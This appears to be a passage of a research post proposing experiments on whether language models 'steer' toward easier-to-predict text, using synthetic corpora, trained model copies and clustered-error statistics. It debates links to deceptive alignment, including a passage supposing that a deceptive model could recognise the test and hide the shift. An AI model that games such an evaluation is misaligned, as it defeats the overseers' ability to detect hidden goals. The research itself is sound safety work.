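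The two choices don't have to match perfectly. Write $a$ for the probability that the earlier self pressed, given that the agent presses now, and $b$ for the probability that it pressed, given that the agent refrains. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10a$, and refraining is worth $-10b$. Refraining is better when

$$a - b > 0.1.$$

In Krueger's game, cooperating subtracts half a point and a cooperative past adds one point. An agent that reasons this way would cooperate only if doing so raised the probability of a cooperative past by more than one half. In the button example, this kind of reasoning leads to a gain much more easily.

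A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient training should discourage such reasoning, because it rewards defecting regardless of what the agent believes about its earlier self. The commenter expects that selection between whole policies could instead favour agents that cooperate with their copies, which is consistent with the results of population-based training.

An agent may also have reason to refrain because it doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose that pressing the button gives an agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. If it doesn't know its step, it has to consider that it may be one of the agents that lose points. If the probability that it is past step 1,000 is $P$, its expected gain from pressing is $1 - 10P$ points, so it should refrain if $P$ is above 10%.

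The post also applies this to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. Suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions before awarding points. If one player cooperates and the other defects, each gets 0.5 points on average. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since it earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector.

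Both kinds of reasoning could affect a language model in Krueger's game if every round looks the same. An experimenter could include the round number and the model's previous action in the prompt. The round number would make the model less uncertain about which round it was in. If the model could also see whether it had cooperated in the previous round, its present choice would give it no further evidence about that. If it cooperated only when the previous action was hidden, correlated choice would be a likely explanation. If it also cooperated when the action was visible, it might be valuing later reward, though a model following functional decision theory could do the same.

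## A test that combines the controls

In each experiment so far, something other than steering could explain what looks like steering. In the two-option test, a letter might lose probability because of the words beside it. A prompt may imply how the text will end. A model that cooperates with its later self may be imitating a careful person. A single experiment could address all three problems by combining the controls for each. Researchers have run several parts of this experiment, but the combination is a proposal.

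### A corpus with known probabilities

A base model that steered would give some tokens a probability different from their true frequency in its training text. Nobody knows that frequency for every context in ordinary text, but researchers who generate a corpus with a program can calculate it.

In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) did this with English-like text. They derived a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences with a probability for each rule, from 500,000 sentences in books. They generated 7.5 million sentences from it and trained small models on them. On a sample of 1,100 tokens, a perfect predictor would have had a perplexity of 183.1, while a small model with GPT-2's design reached 192.8. Imperfect learning therefore raised the model's loss by about 0.05 nats per token.

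*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) trained a GPT-2 model on web text, then trained new models on its output. After training on a million sequences, the new models gave sequences they hadn't seen less probability than the GPT-2 model did, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sequences. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't remove it. Since this happens without steering, a wrong probability isn't enough evidence of steering. The experiment also needs a comparison token that is equally common but has no effect on the later text.

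The model also needs a fair standard of comparison. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares a transformer's loss with that of two predictors, one that knows the hidden settings behind a text and the best predictor that must infer them. Only the excess over the second is loss the model could have avoided. The corpus proposed here removes the difference between the two predictors by stating in the text everything that affects the key token's probability.

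### One exchange in six versions

Each text in this corpus is a short exchange in which an assistant has two sentences to choose from, one polite and one rude, labelled A and B in random order. The assistant names a letter, which the program generating the corpus picks at random with equal probability. Some neutral text follows, and the assistant then says one of the sentences. The polite sentence is always followed by the same farewell, while the rude one is followed by a quarrel that varies every time and adds 30 nats more prediction loss than the farewell.

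Each exchange starts with an arbitrary word that indicates which of two rules applies. In linked exchanges, the assistant names a letter and then, nine times out of ten, says the sentence with that letter. In severed exchanges, a separate fair draw determines the sentence in advance, regardless of which letter the assistant names. The words beside the letters are the same in both kinds of exchange. This improves on Murphy and Kinniment's repetition comparison, in which the two kinds of prompt also differed in wording. The two signal words should swap meanings in half of the training runs.

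Some exchanges also open with an accurate description of their ending as polite or, in the reversed version, rude. The rest have no description. Combining the two rules with the three kinds of opening gives six versions.

The measure is again the log-odds difference, here in favour of the polite sentence's letter. Its true value is zero without a description. In linked exchanges, the rule for prediction given an outcome gives a value of 2.20 when the description describes a polite ending and −2.20 when it describes a rude one. In severed exchanges, the value is always zero because the ending carries no information about the letter.

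The described exchanges also test whether the model has learned the rules. A model that showed no shift without a description might have failed to learn that the letter affects the ending. If it reaches 2.20 and −2.20 with descriptions, we can rule out that explanation.

A test for imitation needs a corpus with two assistants who have different habits. Suppose Tom always picks his letter by the fair draw, while Mira picks the polite sentence's letter 80% of the time in linked exchanges. A model that imitates both accurately will show a difference of 1.39 for Mira and zero for Tom. But a model might apply some of Mira's habit to Tom, so some training runs should leave her out.

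| Explanation | No description, linked | No description, severed | Ending described, linked | Ending described, severed | Extra loss on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with nearby words | Toward polite | The same shift | The same shift for either ending | The same shift | Yes, linked or severed |
| Prediction given an outcome | None | None | Toward the described ending | None | None |
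| Imitation | Toward polite for Mira only | None | Toward the described ending, plus Mira's habit | None | None |
| Compromise on the loss | Toward polite for both assistants | None | Toward the described ending | None | Yes, if linked and undescribed |

A model that compromises on the loss accepts extra loss on the letter to get later text that is easier to predict. This effect should vanish when a description gives the ending, because the letter can then no longer change which ending comes. A model may do several of these things at once, and their effects on the log-odds then roughly add up.

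### Reading the differences

Here is an invented set of log-odds differences for Tom's exchanges, from a base model with no further training.

| Description | Linked | Severed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Ends politely | 2.35 | 0.25 |
| Ends rudely | −1.95 | 0.15 |

Without a description, the model favours the polite sentence's letter by 0.20 even when the letter changes nothing, which looks like association. The shift is 0.35 larger in linked exchanges, and association can't explain this increase because the nearby words are the same.

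In linked exchanges, the two described endings lie 4.30 apart, or 2.15 on either side of their midpoint. This is close to the correct 2.20, so the model has learned the link. The midpoint is 0.20, the same as the association effect, so the extra 0.35 disappears when the letter can't affect the ending. In severed exchanges, the description moves the letter by only 0.05, so the word "politely" has little effect by itself.

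This is the pattern a compromise would produce. The correct probability for the polite sentence's letter is 50%, but the model gives it 63% in linked exchanges and 55% in severed ones. These errors raise its loss only slightly, by 0.037 and 0.005 nats respectively. If the model were writing the text itself, moving from 55% to 63% would make the farewell about 7 percentage points more likely and reduce its later loss by about 2 nats.

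But 0.037 nats is less than the average error per token of Jumelet and Zuidema's model, so a model could easily learn the two rules slightly wrong and produce a gap of 0.35 by accident. Accidental gaps should differ in direction between training runs, whereas a compromise should always favour the easier text. A mirrored corpus, with stock quarrels and varied farewells, would be a stronger check. A compromise of the same size would then favour the rude sentence, lowering the undescribed linked figure from 0.55 to −0.15. If the figure stayed at 0.55, the model would be favouring polite endings for some other reason.

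### Four copies of the model

The test so far uses only a base model. To find out what further training adds, the experimenter would make four copies of it and leave the first unchanged. The second would learn, through prompt distillation, to behave without a description as the base model does when the description says the exchange will end politely. The third would train on only those of the base model's own samples that end politely. The fourth would write exchanges and receive a reward of 1 for each polite ending, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. All three kinds of training would use both linked and severed exchanges.

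The results of the earlier section on promised outcomes give each copy a target for Tom's undescribed exchanges.

| Copy | Linked | Severed | Extra loss on the letter in linked exchanges, original corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt-distilled | 2.20 | 0 | 0.51 nats |
| Trained on selected samples, one round | 2.20 | 0 | 0.51 nats |
| Trained for reward, penalty strength 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.07 nats |

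Steering caused by a prompt appears only when the description is present, while steering produced by training appears without it, but only in linked exchanges. If a trained copy shifts just as much in severed exchanges, it has learned to favour letters beside polite words, the possibility that Murphy and Kinniment couldn't exclude in 2022.

The trained copies do worse on the original corpus because developers trained them toward a different distribution. A distilled copy whose loss there is 0.51 nats higher may still predict its own training text perfectly, so the extra loss is direct evidence of a compromise only in the untouched copy. This design also cannot distinguish the distilled copy from the one trained on selected samples, because both have the same target. Adding a gamble with three possible results could distinguish either of them from the reward-trained copy.

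The distilled copy should be trained on text generated by the prompted model (the teacher). This is the usual method, used in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), and the unprompted model (the student) learns from that text. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student generates the text and learns to match the teacher's predictions on it. The student's letter then affects the later text on which it has to match the teacher. If the updates account for the letter's effect on later mismatches, an imperfect student could learn to favour letters after which the teacher is easier to match. The on-policy version should therefore be a separate copy.

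Giving a distilled model its old prompt back can also make it less accurate. This happened in most of the settings in *When Context Returns* (2026), and the prompt could overturn answers that were right without it. A strange result for the distilled copy with a description might therefore be a side effect of distillation.

Reward training also has side effects. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models tuned on human feedback became worse at predicting arbitrary documents and concentrated their probability on phrases that recur across their answers to the same prompt. The experimenter should therefore measure the reward-trained copy's loss on other tokens as well, to see whether any change is specific to the letter.

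### What researchers have already run

The closest experiment is in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025). They trained transformers from scratch to multiply together a string of numbers, each 1 or −1. In one corpus, a quarter of the answers showed the multiplication step by step and the rest gave only the product. For strings of 50 numbers, the models learned the steps and got the long answers right. When they gave a short answer, they could only guess the product and were right half the time.

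When sampled, the models wrote long answers at the same rate as the corpus, whereas a model that steered toward correct answers would have written them more often. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the proper loss and prove a similar result for a simpler linear model. This is good evidence that small models are consequence-blind about correctness. It is little evidence about whether they steer toward easy text, because both kinds of answer become predictable after the second token.

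They then trained the models on their own correct samples. If all the long answers are correct but only half the short ones are, the odds of a long answer double with each round, so their share rises from 25% to 40% and then 57%. Training for reward also moved the models to long answers, and accuracy reached 100%.

Their results also show why the experimenter should read probabilities directly. When the software always chose the most likely token, models trained on corpora where fewer than about a third of the answers were long wrote only short answers, even though they assigned the right probabilities to long and short answers.

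Researchers have built corpora with known probabilities, checked a base model's choice between two branches, and measured how selection and reward change that choice. Murphy and Kinniment ran the controls for label and order. Nobody appears to have crossed a description of the outcome with a severed outcome, or compared a distilled copy with the other models in the same test.

A result from small models trained on artificial exchanges might not hold for large models. To address this, researchers could continue training a large base model on ordinary text with the exchanges mixed in. The true probabilities would be known only inside the exchanges. Using made-up words in the exchanges, as in the invented-language version of Krueger's game, would reduce the influence of what the model had already learned.

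### How many trials are 1,088 prompts?

Murphy and Kinniment made the 1,088 prompts in the 2022 test by putting about 32 sets of options into about 25 templates. If a model reacts unusually strongly to one obscenity, it will probably do so in every prompt that contains that obscenity. The experimenter therefore learns less from the 34 or so prompts made from one set than from 34 unrelated prompts.

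The statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1).$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of prompts per set, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same set. Nobody has published $\rho$ for the 2022 prompts. If it were 0.3, the design effect would be $1 + 0.3 \times 33 = 10.9$. The 1,088 prompts would then give about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{10.9}$, or about 3.3, times as large as one calculated without accounting for the sets. This correction would reduce a shift of five standard errors to about 1.5.

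The experimenter needs more sets, because more templates would hardly help. With 32 sets and a correlation of 0.3 between prompts in the same set, even a million prompts would provide no more information than 107 independent ones.

A correction of this size isn't unusual. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times the naive one. On the other two benchmarks, the ratios were 1.88 and 1.10. The formula is

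$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the result for prompt $i$ in set $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and $n$ is the number of prompts. Adding up the deviations within each set before squaring them means that errors in the same direction count more heavily.

Miller also recommends comparing results question by question. Here, $s_{i,c}$ would be the linked result minus the severed result for the same options and template, which cancels any effect peculiar to an obscenity. If the two results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

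With only 32 sets, the corrected formula can still give error bars that are too narrow. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known answers and found that clustered standard errors understated the uncertainty in small samples. They recommend Bayesian models that represent the clusters explicitly. The shared templates add another source of correlation. Mixed models can divide the variation among several such sources, and Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST.

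To see how many sets the new experiment needs, suppose that the average difference between linked and severed exchanges varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 1. To detect a true difference of 0.35 with 80% probability at the usual 5% level, the experimenter needs

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.35^2} \approx 64$$

sets. With 32, the chance of detecting it is about one half.

Showing that a base model does *not* steer takes many more sets, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. If the limit here were 0.1, the experiment would need about 860 sets to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of zero. Writing the options for that many sets by hand would take a lot of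 work, but a program could generate them easily. The method also compares two samples from one model, which should show no difference, and includes changes with a known effect, which the test should detect.

These calculations describe one trained model. A claim about what a kind of training produces also needs several training runs, because all the prompts given to one run belong to the same cluster. Tsilivis and colleagues mostly used three runs, which is enough to show a large effect but not to rule out a small one.

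### Is this the right thing to measure?

Christiano doubted that a good test of this kind of myopia would be very valuable. He wrote that people mostly care about the probability of deceptive alignment, and that he wouldn't have guessed this type of myopia was among the five most important risk factors to track or ways to monitor the risk.

Murphy said he would answer this point later, but another of his comments partly answers it. He thought a myopic model, one that optimizes only its prediction of the next token, was plausibly exempt from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as power. He worried that a non-myopic model, or more likely a larger one trained in the same way, could develop this tendency. He conceded that even a myopic model might simulate a character that had it.

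Christiano's objection seems right about models trained for reward. Almost any such model should shift toward the rewarded ending, whether or not it would deceive anyone. If 95% of harmless reward-trained models and all deceptive ones showed the shift, finding it would multiply the odds that a model is deceptive by only about 1.05. A deceptive model that recognised the test could also hide the shift, so not finding it would be weak evidence that a model is harmless.

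The objection is weaker for base models, where theory predicts no shift. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of harmless base models showed a shift, compared with half of those that had acquired goals of their own. Finding a shift would then multiply the odds that a model had its own goals by 25. The real percentages are unknown, but the example suggests that a shift in the untouched copy would be the experiment's strongest warning sign, even though that copy is the least likely to show one.

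Another commenter saw a different use for this work. He thought that many people believe, with little basis, that reinforcement learning leads to agent-like thinking in a way that supervised training doesn't. Comparing the copy trained on selected samples with the one trained for reward would test part of that belief. If both matched their targets, the kind of training would matter less than which endings it favoured.

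One commenter also objected that the 2022 definition was more a compelling metaphor than a useful technical concept. He pointed out that beam search, which searches for a highly probable continuation, would remove almost all myopia within a sentence, yet he found it hard to believe that turning it on would make any real difference to alignment.

The proposed corpus illustrates his point. As with the rare token "~!@", a thorough search would favour the branch with the easy text. In this corpus, it would favour the polite sentence's letter in linked exchanges only, even if the model gave both letters exactly 50%. The output would show the pattern of a compromise, but the model would be unchanged and no more likely to deceive anyone.

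One reply is that the experiment reads the model's probabilities before any search, so beam search can't shift them. Beam search also selects only for probable text, using a rule that the developers wrote and can switch off. If the probabilities themselves shifted, the model would have learned to favour an ending, and developers wouldn't necessarily know which one or how to remove the preference.

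This doesn't answer the commenter's other doubt about whether myopia within a sentence is evidence about the timescales on which actions matter. The experimenter could look into that by lengthening the neutral text between the letter and the ending from ten tokens to ten thousand. If the shift faded after a few dozen tokens, it would have little to do with plans that span a deployment. The experimenter could also move the ending into a separate conversation. A commenter who disliked the token-level definition thought that steering across conversations would fairly clearly violate designers' assumptions about how these models work, because each completion should depend only on the training data and its own prompt.
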